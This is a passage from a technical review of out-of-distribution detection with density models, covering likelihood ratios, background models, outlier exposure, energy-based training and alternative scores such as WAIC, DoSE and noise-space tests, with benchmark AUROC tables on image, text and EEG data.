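The ratio can also repair the ranking right beside the data. In the earlier example of data spread uniformly over a unit square, a kernel estimator of bandwidth $h$ gave an anomaly just outside a side more density than an inlier at the corner. Take a second estimator of bandwidth $3h$ as the background. For small $h$, the expected values are:

| Location | Bandwidth $h$ | Bandwidth $3h$ | Ratio |
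|---|---|---|---|
| Deep inside the square | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Middle of a side | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Corner | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| $h/2$ outside the middle of a side | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.71 |

At the corner, both estimates fall to a quarter of their interior value whatever the bandwidth, so the ratio stays at 1. Outside the square, the narrow estimate falls faster than the wide one. A ratio threshold between 0.71 and 1 accepts the corner and rejects the anomaly, which no density threshold could do.

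In the ten-dimensional cube, a density threshold low enough to keep the corners also accepted points up to $3.1h$ outside the middle of a face. At that distance the ratio is 0.006, compared with 1 at the corners.

The correction is incomplete near the corners, because the ratio rises above 1 just inside an edge. For the square, a threshold of 1 still accepts points up to $0.45h$ outside the boundary at about $1.35h$ along a side from a corner. In the ten-dimensional cube, the corresponding distance is about $2.2h$.

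### When both models agree

Dividing by the background model's likelihood removes whatever the two models have in common, including useful evidence. For example, a faulty scanner might print a grey stripe across the area around the subject of every picture. If the stripe lowers the log-likelihood by 1,000 bits under both models, the log ratio does not change. A threshold on the likelihood alone would therefore detect a fault that the ratio misses.

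A ratio can detect over-generalisation only where the two models over-generalise by different amounts. Suppose the square has an empty hole of radius $h/10$, and an anomaly falls in its centre. The narrow estimate there is 0.995 and the wide one 0.999, because both bandwidths are much too large to resolve the hole. The ratio is therefore 0.996, practically the same as for an inlier.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem describe the cancellation in terms of averages. If the inputs come from a distribution $Q$, the main model is $P_\theta$ and the background is $R$, then

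$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(x)}{r(x)}\right] = \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,R) - \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_\theta).$$

The entropy of $Q$, which lets simple images score too high, has disappeared. They suggest this may explain why ratios work, if the main model is good and the anomalies are at least roughly as close to the background as the normal inputs are.

Cancelling the entropy is not enough, because the background model in the denominator must also match the anomalies more closely than it matches the normal inputs. In the earlier Gaussian example with 3,072 dimensions, anomalies had 0.9 times the spread of normal inputs and a log-likelihood 292 nats higher on average. If the background has twice the normal spread, the entropy cancels, but the anomalies' log-likelihood ratio is still 219 nats higher on average. Adding independent Gaussian noise to the training inputs would produce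 such a wide background. If the background has 0.8 times the normal spread, the normal inputs' ratio is higher by 164 nats.

### General images and compressors as the background

A background model can be trained on corrupted training data or on a different dataset. Schirrmeister and colleagues trained theirs on the Tiny Images collection, so that dividing by the background model's likelihood would remove the effect of local patterns that all photographs share.

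They also tried PNG as the denominator, following the complexity correction of Serrà and colleagues. A lossless compressor implies a probability of about $2^{-L}$ for an image it stores in $L$ bits. The table gives AUROCs with Glow as the main model.

| Training data | Anomalies | No denominator | PNG | Glow on general images | PixelCNN++ on general images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.088 | 0.754 | 0.939 | 0.166 |
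| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 0.693 | 0.836 | 0.892 | 0.168 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.517 | 0.573 | 0.668 | 0.534 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.492 | 0.441 | 0.528 | 0.542 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.983 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

PixelCNN++ is a better density model than Glow, but it was a poor denominator for Glow on most of these pairs. It improves on Glow's likelihoods much more for CIFAR images than for house numbers, so dividing by its likelihood lowers the scores of the normal images more. When PixelCNN++ was also the main model, the AUROC for house numbers rose to 0.944. The two models' biases evidently cancel only if they are similar, which is a stricter form of Ren and colleagues' assumption about the background.

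The last row covers a case that neither Ren and colleagues nor Serrà and colleagues tested, where the likelihood already detects anomalies without correction. Dividing by PNG made detection much worse in this case, but dividing by the general Glow did not harm it.

The matched ratio helped far less with the two CIFAR pairs, where the anomalies are close to the training data. Both CIFAR sets came from the Tiny Images collection, so the general model should fit the anomalies well, but it also fits the normal images well. The ratio then depends on small differences between the normal images and the anomalies.

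Limiting the background model to nearby pixels has a similar effect to training it on other data. The local PixelCNN of Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh can serve as the denominator of a likelihood ratio, with their full model as the numerator. The full model improves on the local one mainly for CIFAR-10, the normal data, so the average log ratio is highest for CIFAR-10, whereas the likelihood alone is highest for the house-number images.

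### Pretrained language models

Users of language models often have a suitable pair of models already. A developer takes a model pretrained on a vast range of text and fine-tunes it on a narrower set, such as legal documents. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues use the pretrained model as the proxy for anomalies and score a text by

$$S(x) = \frac{p_{\text{pretrained}}(x)}{p_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x)},$$

where a high value indicates an anomaly. Both likelihoods come from the loss that training software computes anyway, so the method needs no further training. The fine-tuned model also starts as a copy of the pretrained one, which makes it likely that the two treat grammar and common words in much the same way.

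Their argument for this proxy is that a uniform distribution over characters produces almost nothing recognisable as language. The proxy assumes that anomalies will at least be meaningful text, which is a strong assumption but usually safer than assuming a uniform distribution.

The tests on far anomalies used 20 Newsgroups, a set of online discussion posts, as the normal data. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and for the best competing method, which measures distances in the feature space of another pretrained language model.

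| Anomalies | Likelihood | Likelihood ratio | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, sentences from film reviews | 0.008 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| RTE, pairs of statements to compare | 0.063 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| IMDB, full film reviews | 0.755 | 1.000 | 0.990 |

The contrast with the likelihood is less impressive than it looks, because the likelihood column uses the pretrained model, which never learned which texts count as normal. A text's log-likelihood is also a sum over its words, so short sentences tend to score higher than long posts, which may account for much of the apparent inversion on SST-2. The comparison with the rival method is fairer, and the ratio does at least as well there. But Zhang, Xiao and colleagues themselves consider far anomalies relatively easy to detect in text.

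They mention an earlier study that found that the same ratio performed worse than contrastive learning, which trains features to separate different texts. That study used smaller models, and they report that the ratio overtakes contrastive learning as models grow.

Short questions contain too little text for the ratio to work reliably. The proposed solution is to let the fine-tuned model answer and then score the question and answer together. One test used MetaMath, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on mathematics problems. When asked whether the United States has nuclear power plants, MetaMath calculated a percentage of states and concluded that the answer was 30. For some sets of short questions, including the answer consistently improved detection.

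### Estimating the ratio directly

A ratio does not require two density models. If a classifier learns to distinguish anomalies from normal inputs using equal numbers of each, and gives the probability of an anomaly as $c(x)$, then by Bayes' rule

$$\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)} = \frac{c(x)}{1-c(x)}.$$

An output of 0.8 corresponds to a ratio of 4. Unequal numbers only multiply every ratio by a constant, which the threshold can absorb.

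*Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Hölle, Kellermann and Belagiannis, 2025) applies likelihood ratios to street scenes, where a detector should mark every pixel that belongs to an unknown object. The method trains a small classifier on features from DINOv2, a pretrained vision network, using street images with objects pasted in from ordinary photographs. The classifier therefore learns a likelihood ratio against the pasted objects, which stand in for real anomalies.

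Their main concern is what the classifier does far from its training data. They demonstrate the problem with two Gaussians of variance 1 and means of −0.4 and 0.4, where an ordinary classifier becomes very confident at points where it has almost no training data. The confidence is justified in this example, because the true ratio is $e^{0.8x}$, which is about 122 at $x = 6$. But the classifier is extrapolating, and with real features the extrapolation may be wrong.

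The alternative network outputs an amount of evidence for each side, adds 1 to both amounts, and divides the anomaly total by the normal total. With 8 units of evidence for an anomaly and none for a normal pixel, the ratio is 9. With almost no evidence either way, the ratio is close to 1, however far the input is from the training data. At a threshold that caught 95% of anomalous pixels, the average false-alarm rate over five benchmarks fell from 4.41% with an ordinary classifier to 2.50%. The largest gain was on a set of real obstacles such as boxes and pallets, where the rate fell from 6.63% to 1.20%. These obstacles differ a lot from the pasted objects, so keeping the ratio near 1 when evidence is weak helped most where the pasted objects were the least accurate proxy for anomalies.

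The benchmarks do not separate anomalies near the training data from those far from it, but the detector often missed the tyres and parts of the trailers on unknown vehicles because known vehicles in the training images have the same parts.

*A Likelihood Ratio-Based Approach to Segmenting Unknown Objects* (Nayal, Shoeb and Güney, 2024) uses similar features and pasted objects, but also counts the original network's confidence in its known classes as evidence that a pixel is normal. On the four benchmarks both methods share, its average false-alarm rate is 3.6%, against 3.0% for Hölle and colleagues. Its average precision, which reflects how many flagged pixels are truly anomalous, is 90.5%, against 89.8%.

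Classifiers estimate the ratio poorly when the two distributions hardly overlap. Many different boundaries then separate the training examples perfectly, and the examples no longer determine how large the ratio is. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation*, avoid the direct comparison by using a gradual path of distributions $p_t$ from the reference $p_0$ to the normal data $p_1$. The log ratio is the sum of the small changes along the path:

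$$\log\frac{p_1(x)}{p_0(x)} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial}{\partial t}\log p_t(x)\,dt.$$

Earlier methods of this kind ran a network at many points along the path and added up the results. Chen and colleagues write the change over time as a weighted sum of fixed curves whose integrals they compute in advance. The network therefore runs only once per input, to output the weights (400 in the image experiments).

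They tested the method on raw pixels, using 300,000 Tiny Images pictures as the reference set and CIFAR-10 as the normal data. The AUROC was 0.86 for near anomalies (CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet) and 0.92 for far ones (MNIST and SVHN). Estimators that compared the normal and reference data directly rarely exceeded 0.60 overall. Older path-based methods were at best about as accurate as the new method, but took at least 284 seconds for an evaluation that the new method completed in about 37 seconds.

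A near AUROC of 0.86 is much higher than the 0.668 that Schirrmeister and colleagues obtained on CIFAR-100 by dividing the likelihoods of two flows. It is close to the 0.87 that Järve and colleagues obtained with a diffusion likelihood, which needed features from a classifier trained on labels. But the near AUROC was only 0.61 with CIFAR-100 as the normal data. A hundred varied classes resemble a general collection of pictures more than ten do, so the ratio may have little difference to detect.

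Training a classifier does not guarantee a useful ratio, even with the two distributions that Ren and colleagues used. They also trained a classifier to separate normal inputs from corrupted copies, but its AUROC was only 0.455 for MNIST digits and 0.508 for house numbers. Dividing two density models worked well on both. They searched different corruption rates for the two methods, so the comparison is not exact. They suggest that features that distinguish corrupted inputs may not distinguish other anomalies.

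### What the denominator assumes

The Neyman–Pearson lemma guarantees the best test only for anomalies drawn from the distribution in the denominator. Nayal and colleagues point out that this distribution is hard to specify, given the "unbounded diversity" of what may appear outside the training data. Corrupted inputs, general photographs, human language and pasted objects are all guesses at it. If the guess is wrong, the ratio may rank inputs worse than the density alone, as happened with PNG when the normal images were house numbers.

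Using density alone also requires a guess about anomalies, since it in effect assumes they are uniformly distributed. Järve and colleagues defend this assumption as one option when nothing is known about likely anomalies, and recommend using such knowledge where it exists. The objection that ratios require a guess therefore applies more to describing them as methods that need only normal data than to the ratios themselves.

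Likelihood ratios vary in how much outside knowledge they need. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem note that using a compressor or a general image model requires knowing what type of data the anomalies will be, while Ren and colleagues' background model requires no additional data. More specific knowledge tends to help. In Schirrmeister and colleagues' test on MRI scans, the ratio to a model of general photographs raised the AUROC from 0.533 to 0.683. The ratio to a model of all four scan types, which had been trained on the types of scan it was meant to help detect, raised it to 0.783.

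Knowledge of anomalies can also enter through tuning. Ren and colleagues chose the corruption rate and weight penalty by measuring detection on other anomalies: letters from NotMNIST for the clothing model, grey versions of CIFAR-10 images for the photograph model, and genera discovered from 2011 to 2016 for the DNA model. None of these were the test anomalies, but the choice of settings mattered. In one run with the clothing model, the AUROC on the letters ranged from 0.358 to 0.798 across nine settings.

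Ren and colleagues also tried tuning without any foreign data, using clothing images with 2% of the pixels randomised as artificial anomalies. This led them to choose a corruption rate of 10% and a strong weight penalty. These settings gave an AUROC of 0.958 on MNIST digits, and they conclude that the method is easy to tune. But in the run with the letters, the same settings gave an AUROC of only 0.414, worse than guessing. The AUROC on the artificial anomalies was 0.989, so a user who tuned on them would have had no warning of this.

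## Other remedies: changing the training or the score

Some remedies other than density ratios change the training so that the model places less density outside the data, which addresses over-generalisation directly. Others keep the model and use it to compute a different score, which can include information that an input's density leaves out.

### Lowering the density of known outliers

Maximum likelihood imposes almost no penalty for density in the wrong place. Outlier exposure, a method from 2018, adds a penalty at chosen points. The model trains on a set of outliers as well as on the normal data, and its objective, as given in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), is the usual loss plus a weighted loss for the outliers. *An Outlier Exposure Approach to Improve Visual Anomaly Detection Performance* (2022), a study of anomaly detection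 for mobile robots, writes this out for a RealNVP flow. Let $\ell(x) = -\log p_\theta(x)$, and let $x_n$ be a normal input and $x_a$ an outlier. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(x_n)] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\ \gamma + \ell(x_n) - \ell(x_a))\big].$$

The second term is zero once the outlier's negative log-likelihood exceeds the normal input's by the margin $\gamma$. Until then, minimising it raises the density of the normal input and lowers that of the outlier. Without the margin, training could keep lowering the outlier's density forever. Under the Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the average negative log-likelihood is 10,641 bits for a test photograph and 7,339 bits for a house number. With a margin of 500 bits, this pair would add 500 + 10,641 − 7,339 = 3,802 bits to the loss.

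Zhang and colleagues added a similar penalty on MNIST digits to a model trained on clothing images, and found that the normal data lost little likelihood. The first experiments with outlier exposure also reduced the inversion between CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

The result depends on the choice of outliers. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a flow to reject house numbers, and it still gave faces about as high a likelihood as CIFAR-10 photographs. A broad collection of outliers covers more cases, but somebody has to gather it, and for near anomalies it must include images that closely resemble the normal ones. Such a collection can easily contain normal images by mistake. If some of the outliers show trucks, training lowers the density the model assigns to the trucks in CIFAR-10.

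### Lowering the density of the model's own samples

An energy-based model can find places to lower the density without a set of outliers. Its network outputs a number $E_\theta(x)$, the energy, and the density is

$$p_\theta(x) = \frac{e^{-E_\theta(x)}}{Z_\theta}, \qquad Z_\theta = \int e^{-E_\theta(x)}\,dx.$$

Low energy means high density. Nobody can compute $Z_\theta$ for images, but it is the same for every input, so the energy alone is enough to rank them. The gradient of the negative log-likelihood is

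$$\nabla_\theta E_\theta(x) - \mathbb{E}_{x^-\sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta E_\theta(x^-)\big],$$

where the second term comes from $Z_\theta$ and requires samples $x^-$ from the model, called negative samples. One update works as follows:

1. Take a batch of training inputs.
2. Produce negative samples by starting from some set of points and moving each one in many small steps towards lower energy, with a little random noise added at every step.
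3. Subtract the average energy of the negative samples from that of the training inputs.
4. Adjust the network's weights to reduce this difference, which lowers the energy of the training inputs and raises that of the negative samples.

Suppose the inputs fall into three cells, with half the data in each of the first two and none in the third. A model with zero energy everywhere gives each cell a third of the probability. The gradient for a cell's energy is its share of the data minus its share of the model's probability. This is 1/6 for each of the first two cells and −1/3 for the third. A gradient descent step of size 1 changes the energies to −1/6, −1/6 and 1/3, which lowers the third cell's probability from 33% to 23%.

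This is still maximum likelihood, and it corrects a region only in proportion to the probability the model assigns to it. If the empty cell held one millionth of the probability, the gradient for its energy would also be one millionth. A region with high density but almost no probability, like the one around house numbers in a Glow, would almost never appear among exact samples. In practice, the chains of small steps are too short to produce exact samples, so their starting points largely determine which regions training corrects.

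*Energy-Based Models for Anomaly Detection* (2023) chooses those starting points with an autoencoder already trained on the normal data. The method, manifold projection-diffusion recovery, moves each training input to the autoencoder's approximation of the data manifold and perturbs it along that surface, which gives a point $\tilde x$. A first chain of small steps starts from $\tilde x$ and stays on the surface. A second chain continues from there in the full input space and draws the negative sample from

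$$p_\theta(x\mid\tilde x) \propto e^{-E_\theta(x)}\,p(\tilde x\mid x).$$

The second factor keeps the sample close to inputs that could have produced $\tilde x$, so the model learns to recover the original input from its perturbed version. Gaussian pixel noise would mostly produce grainy images, which are easy to reject, while a move along the surface can change the shape of an object. The method should therefore lower the density just beside the data, where near anomalies lie, but only in directions that the autoencoder can represent.

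### Generating samples at the boundary

*Tail of Distribution GAN (TailGAN)* trains a generator to produce inputs at the edge of the normal data. The first step is to fit a variant of a generative adversarial network that, unlike the ordinary kind, also provides a density. A second generator then starts as a copy of the first and learns to minimise the sum of four costs:

- the density of its samples under the first model
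- their distance from the training data
- a cost that is lower when the samples are more diverse
- a cost that rises when distant noise vectors produce nearly identical samples

The first loss term pushes the samples outside the data, and the second keeps them from going far. The method scores a new input by combining the density with a distance.

The tests included near anomalies, such as a digit left out of training and CIFAR-100 images for a model trained on CIFAR-10, as well as X-ray scans of baggage containing knives and bottles. Images from other datasets had a higher distance cost than normal ones, and the paper describes the detection results as competitive with earlier methods. However, the first model determines where the boundary lies. If it gives high density to images of house numbers, nothing leads the second generator to place boundary samples there.

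### Scores from ensembles, fine-tuning and several statistics

The scores in this table require no examples of anomalies, but they differ in what else they need:

| Score | What it measures | Requirements besides a trained density model |
|---|---|---|
| WAIC | Average likelihood and disagreement across several models | Training the other models |
| Likelihood regret | Gain in likelihood from fine-tuning on the input | Further training for every input |
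| Density of states | How common several statistics of the input are | Normal data |
| Noise-space test | Whether the input's noise looks Gaussian | Held-out normal data |
| Path straightness | How directly a flow carries noise to the input | A second condition for comparison |
| Gradient norms | How strongly the input would change each layer | Normal data and a gradient for every input |
| Node likelihoods | Likelihoods of many parts of the input | A batch of inputs and a special type of model |

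Choi and colleagues use an ensemble score called WAIC (Watanabe–Akaike information criterion), which is the mean log-likelihood across five models minus the variance. With Glow models trained on CIFAR-10, WAIC raised the AUROC for SVHN from 0.075 to 1.00. For small ImageNet photographs, which are closer to the training data, the AUROC rose only from 0.938 to 0.956. With VAEs trained on FashionMNIST, the AUROC for MNIST digits rose from 0.423 to 0.766.

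WAIC is particularly effective against inputs whose high likelihood comes from the quirks of one model. Choi and colleagues altered meaningless images to raise their likelihood under a VAE trained on MNIST. WAIC detected these images with an AUROC of 1.00, compared with 0 for the likelihood.

A later replication with flow matching was much less successful. Bomatter and colleagues trained five models on CIFAR-10, and WAIC had an AUROC of 0.332 for SVHN, which is higher than the likelihood's 0.105 but still worse than guessing. With SVHN as the training data and CIFAR-10 as the anomalies, WAIC had an AUROC of 0.745, compared with 0.980 for the likelihood. The variance across models cannot reveal a bias they all share, and it was of little use here because the five models' likelihoods varied about as much on CIFAR-10 as on SVHN. Bomatter and colleagues suspect that flow matching produces more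 stable likelihoods than Glow.

Likelihood regret, which Xiao, Yan and Amit proposed for VAEs in 2020, compares a model with a version of itself fine-tuned on the test input. If fine-tuning changes the parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta_x$, the score is

$$R(x) = \log p_{\theta_x}(x) - \log p_\theta(x).$$

A large gain suggests that the model had not learned to represent such inputs. This is a likelihood ratio that needs no background data, but Bomatter and colleagues point out that the extra optimisation makes it slower.

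The ranking can depend on which parameters the fine-tuning changes. In the earlier Gaussian example with 3,072 dimensions, the anomalies had 0.9 times the spread of the normal inputs. If fine-tuning adjusts only the model's overall spread, the regret averages about 32 nats for anomalies and 0.5 for normal inputs. If it adjusts only the mean, the mean moves all the way to the input, and the regret averages 1,244 nats for anomalies and 1,536 for normal inputs, so the anomalies rank as less anomalous.

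Density of states estimation, or DoSE, computes several statistics $T_j(x)$ and estimates how common each value is among normal inputs. The anomaly score is

$$S(x) = -\sum_j \log k_j\big(T_j(x)\big),$$

where $k_j$ is a one-dimensional kernel density estimate. For flows, the statistics are the log-likelihood, the Gaussian term and the volume term. Like a typicality test, DoSE flags values that are unusually high or unusually low. With Bomatter and colleagues' model of CIFAR-10, it had an AUROC of 0.802 for SVHN, barely above the typicality test's 0.790, and 0.432 for CelebA faces. The gain may be small because the log-likelihood is the sum of the other two terms, so the third statistic adds no new measurement.

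### Goodness-of-fit tests in noise space

The Gaussian term depends only on the length of an image's noise vector and ignores how its 3,072 values are distributed. The noise-space test of Bomatter and colleagues uses two statistics to check whether those values look like independent draws from a standard Gaussian. The first is the Anderson–Darling statistic,

$$A = -D - \sum_{i=1}^{D}\frac{2i-1}{D}\Big[\ln\Phi(z_{(i)}) + \ln\big(1-\Phi(z_{(D+1-i)})\big)\Big],$$

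where $z_{(1)} \le \dots \le z_{(D)}$ are the noise values in ascending order. It grows as their distribution departs from a Gaussian. The second statistic describes how evenly the noise spreads its power over spatial frequencies:

$$C = \frac{\text{standard deviation of the power}}{\text{mean power}}.$$

For white noise, $C$ is about 1. If a tenth of the frequencies averaged 11 times the power of the others, $C$ would be about 2.3.

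Each statistic detects a change that the other misses. Sorting the values of ordinary noise from smallest to largest leaves $A$ unchanged but concentrates the power in a few frequencies, which raises $C$. Doubling every value raises $A$ and leaves $C$ unchanged. The test computes each statistic's percentile among held-out normal images and uses the higher percentile as the score.

Bomatter and colleagues also tested the scores on CIFAR-10 photographs with 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur, snow and JPEG artefacts. The average AUROC was 0.85 for the noise-space test, 0.78 for DoSE, 0.69 for typicality and 0.59 for the likelihood. The noise-space test did worst on reduced contrast, at 0.60, and on fog, at 0.64. The corrupted images are close to the training data, but under OpenOOD's definition a blurry photograph of a dog is still in-distribution. They did not test near anomalies with new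 subjects, such as images from CIFAR-100.

The test also comes with a method for setting the false-alarm rate. One half of the held-out normal images supplies the percentiles of the two statistics, and the other half determines the threshold for the combined score. With $n$ images in total and a target rate $\alpha$, the true rate is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no higher than

$$\alpha + 4\sqrt{\tfrac1n\ln\tfrac4\delta} + \sqrt{\tfrac1n\ln\tfrac2\delta}.$$

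For 5,000 images and $\delta = 0.05$, the two extra terms total 0.146, so a target of 1% guarantees only a rate below 16%. The measured rates on CIFAR-10 were much closer to their targets than this bound requires.

The test has no comparable guarantee against missing anomalies. A perfect flow maps the distribution of normal data to Gaussian noise and every other distribution to something else, but this applies only to whole distributions. A single anomalous image maps to a single noise vector, which can still look like ordinary noise. Whether the test works therefore depends on how real networks map anomalies.

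### Paths between noise and data

Some scores use the whole path between an input and its noise. Heng and colleagues' DiffPath measures how fast a diffusion model's path changes and how strongly it curves. According to Bomatter and colleagues, its AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CelebA was 0.999 when the smaller images were enlarged to match the larger ones, but 0.502 when the larger ones were shrunk instead. Enlarging blurs an image, so the near-perfect result came from the blur rather than the difference between faces and other subjects.

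*Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes two other uses of diffusion models. One examines the learned gradient of the log-density at each noise level. The other turns an input into noise and back, then analyses the reconstruction. The paper's own method examines one part of an input and treats the rest as context. The paper applies it to mispronunciation, where a single phoneme (speech sound) is wrong in otherwise normal speech.

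They used F5-TTS, a speech generator trained with flow matching on about 100,000 hours of recordings. The method runs the flow backwards from a recording to noise and then looks only at the values that belong to one phoneme. Flow matching trains the network on straight lines from noise to data, so a familiar phoneme should follow a fairly straight path. One score divides the distance between the two ends of the path by the path's length. A path that goes 3 units right and 4 units up ends 5 units from its start, so its score is 5/7, or 0.71. Another score averages the cosine of the angle between the direction covered so far and the direction of the endpoint:

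$$\int_0^1 \cos\big[x(t)-x(0),\ x(1)-x(0)\big]\,dt.$$

The test data were 5,180 utterances by 78 children, with mispronounced phonemes labelled. The table gives AUROCs for each score alone and for its relative version, which compares the score under two conditions, much like a likelihood ratio.

| Score | Alone | Relative |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the phoneme | 0.641 | 0.668 |
| Distance divided by path length | 0.525 | 0.701 |
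| Average cosine | 0.516 | 0.738 |

The path scores were almost useless on their own, so straightness does not by itself identify a mispronunciation. In relative form, they did better than the likelihood on anomalies very close to normal speech. But the best method based on speech recognition had an AUROC of 0.915. Cao and colleagues have also tested their scores on real data only in this task.

### Gradients of partly trained models

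Fine-tuning a model on every test input is slow, but the gradient alone indicates how strongly the input would change the model. A small step along the gradient raises the input's log-likelihood by roughly the step size times the gradient's squared length, which is the first part of the gain that likelihood regret measures. In *OOD Detection with Immature Models*, Montazeran and Köthe (2025) compute

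$$s_l(x) = \log\big\|\nabla_{\theta_l}\log p_\theta(x)\big\|^2$$

for the parameters $\theta_l$ of each layer. They fit a Gaussian to each layer's values on normal images and add up the negative log-likelihoods of the new image's values. For ranking, this amounts to the sum of $(s_l-\mu_l)^2/\sigma_l^2$ over the layers, so a gradient can be suspiciously small as well as suspiciously large.

The method itself comes from earlier work. Montazeran and Köthe's question was whether the model has to finish training. They compared Glows after 250 epochs, or passes through the data, with the same models at earlier points. The AUROCs for single images include these:

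| Training data | Anomalies | Partly trained | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.977 (10 epochs) | 0.924 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.865 (100 epochs) | 0.819 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.541 (100 epochs) | 0.414 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, 32 × 32 | 0.589 (100 epochs) | 0.700 |
| ImageNet, 32 × 32 | SVHN | 0.895 (40 epochs) | 0.999 |
| ImageNet, 32 × 32 | CIFAR-10 | 1.000 (40 epochs) | 1.000 |

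Stopping early helped in the first three rows and hurt in the next two. One of those two tested the CIFAR-10 model on small ImageNet photographs, its nearest anomalies. The reported stopping epoch ranges from the first to the 150th, depending on the dataset and the number of images per test. A user without known anomalies would have no obvious way to choose it. Cook and colleagues had the same difficulty when they trained a flow on classifier features.

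The last row is surprising because both datasets consist of everyday photographs. Montazeran and Köthe conclude that the score mainly detects low-level features such as colour and texture. A difference in how the two datasets were shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels could be enough to separate them, just as the blur was enough for DiffPath.

Testing five images at once makes detection easier. For the model fully trained on CIFAR-10, AUROC rose from 0.819 to 0.998 for SVHN and from 0.700 to 0.948 for the ImageNet photographs.

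### Testing a batch against a probabilistic circuit

Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, designed their test for batches from the start. A probabilistic circuit builds a distribution by adding and multiplying simpler ones, so each of its nodes is a distribution over some of the variables. The test averages the likelihood at each of many nodes over the batch, then measures how far these averages are from the ones the circuit predicts. The predicted averages can be calculated exactly, so setting the threshold requires no held-out normal data.

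In one experiment, they trained a circuit on a single MNIST digit, reduced to 7 by 7 black or white pixels, and used the other digits as near anomalies. With a target false-alarm rate of 5%, the test detected 41.9% of single anomalies, while the typicality test detected 62.4%. With batches of ten, the test detected 99.7%, compared with 94.4% for the typicality test. Every image in these batches was an anomaly. If only one in ten were, the average would shift by a tenth as much.

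Calculating the threshold from the model can cause false alarms on large batches of normal images, because a large batch also reveals the model's own errors. With batches of 1,000 normal digits, the false-alarm rate was 17.8% at the reduced size and 82.3% at the full 28 by 28 pixels. The noise-space test avoids this problem by setting its threshold on real normal data.

### Several scores on one model of brain recordings

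Results from different studies are hard to compare because their models differ. In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, Bomatter and Gouk (2026) computed four scores from a single flow-matching model. The model was trained on EEG recordings, which measure the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, from TUAB, a hospital dataset with more than 2,300 participants. Each input was a two-second segment from 19 electrodes, measured 100 times per second, for a total of 3,800 values.

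The anomalies were the normal test recordings with one change that could occur in practice, such as a wrong filter setting or swapped electrodes. The inliers and anomalies therefore differ only in that change, and the mildest changes produce near anomalies. The table gives AUROCs for the mildest and strongest versions of four changes. The last column is the highest class probability from a separate classifier trained to recognise abnormal recordings.

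| Change to the recording | Likelihood | Typicality | DoSE | Noise-space test | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling at 125 Hz | 0.369 | 0.559 | 0.556 | 0.947 | 0.517 |
| Sampling at 200 Hz | 0.143 | 0.816 | 0.826 | 0.989 | 0.383 |
| Two channels swapped | 0.607 | 0.521 | 0.543 | 0.754 | 0.549 |
| All channels shuffled | 0.823 | 0.726 | 0.748 | 0.942 | 0.526 |
| Frequencies below 2 Hz reduced | 0.475 | 0.504 | 0.503 | 0.604 | 0.514 |
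| Frequencies below 8 Hz reduced | 0.367 | 0.546 | 0.544 | 0.872 | 0.446 |
| Frequencies above 45 Hz reduced | 0.461 | 0.507 | 0.505 | 0.822 | 0.499 |
| Frequencies above 15 Hz reduced | 0.016 | 0.975 | 0.974 | 0.990 | 0.511 |

The likelihood inversion occurs here too. A signal sampled at 200 Hz becomes stretched and smoother when a model processes it as 100 Hz data, and removing high frequencies also makes a signal smoother. Both changes raised the likelihood, and flat segments had the highest likelihood. More training data made the likelihood worse at detecting the 200 Hz recordings, although it generally improved the other scores.

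Typicality and DoSE detected strong smoothing but performed close to chance on the mildest changes. The noise-space test had the highest AUROC for all 15 combinations of change and strength. On recordings from a second hospital, DoSE had a slightly higher AUROC in six of the 15, including the two stronger channel shuffles. Bomatter and Gouk helped develop the noise-space test, so a comparison by another group would be stronger evidence.

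They also fitted Gaussians to the classifier's internal features. This detected shuffled channels better than the classifier's confidence did, with an AUROC of up to 0.775, but the AUROC was only 0.285 when frequencies below 8 Hz were reduced.

A further experiment measured whether detection protects the classifier. It was right on 80.5% of normal test recordings but on only 67.5% of an equal mixture of these and their 200 Hz versions. Its accuracy on the altered recordings was therefore about 54.5%, where guessing gives 50%. Bomatter and Gouk then let it abstain:

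| Filter | Share of the mixture answered | Accuracy on those answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 67.5% |
| Classifier's confidence | 89.2% | 69.3% |
| Noise-space test | 49.5% | 80.7% |
| Both | 43.7% | 84.1% |

The noise-space test removed nearly all the altered recordings, and the confidence filter removed normal recordings that were hard to classify. When all the recordings were normal, 86.9% still passed both filters. However, the altered recordings had the 200 Hz change, which the noise-space test detects almost perfectly. For the mildest reduction of low frequencies, the test's AUROC is 0.604, so most of those recordings would reach the classifier.
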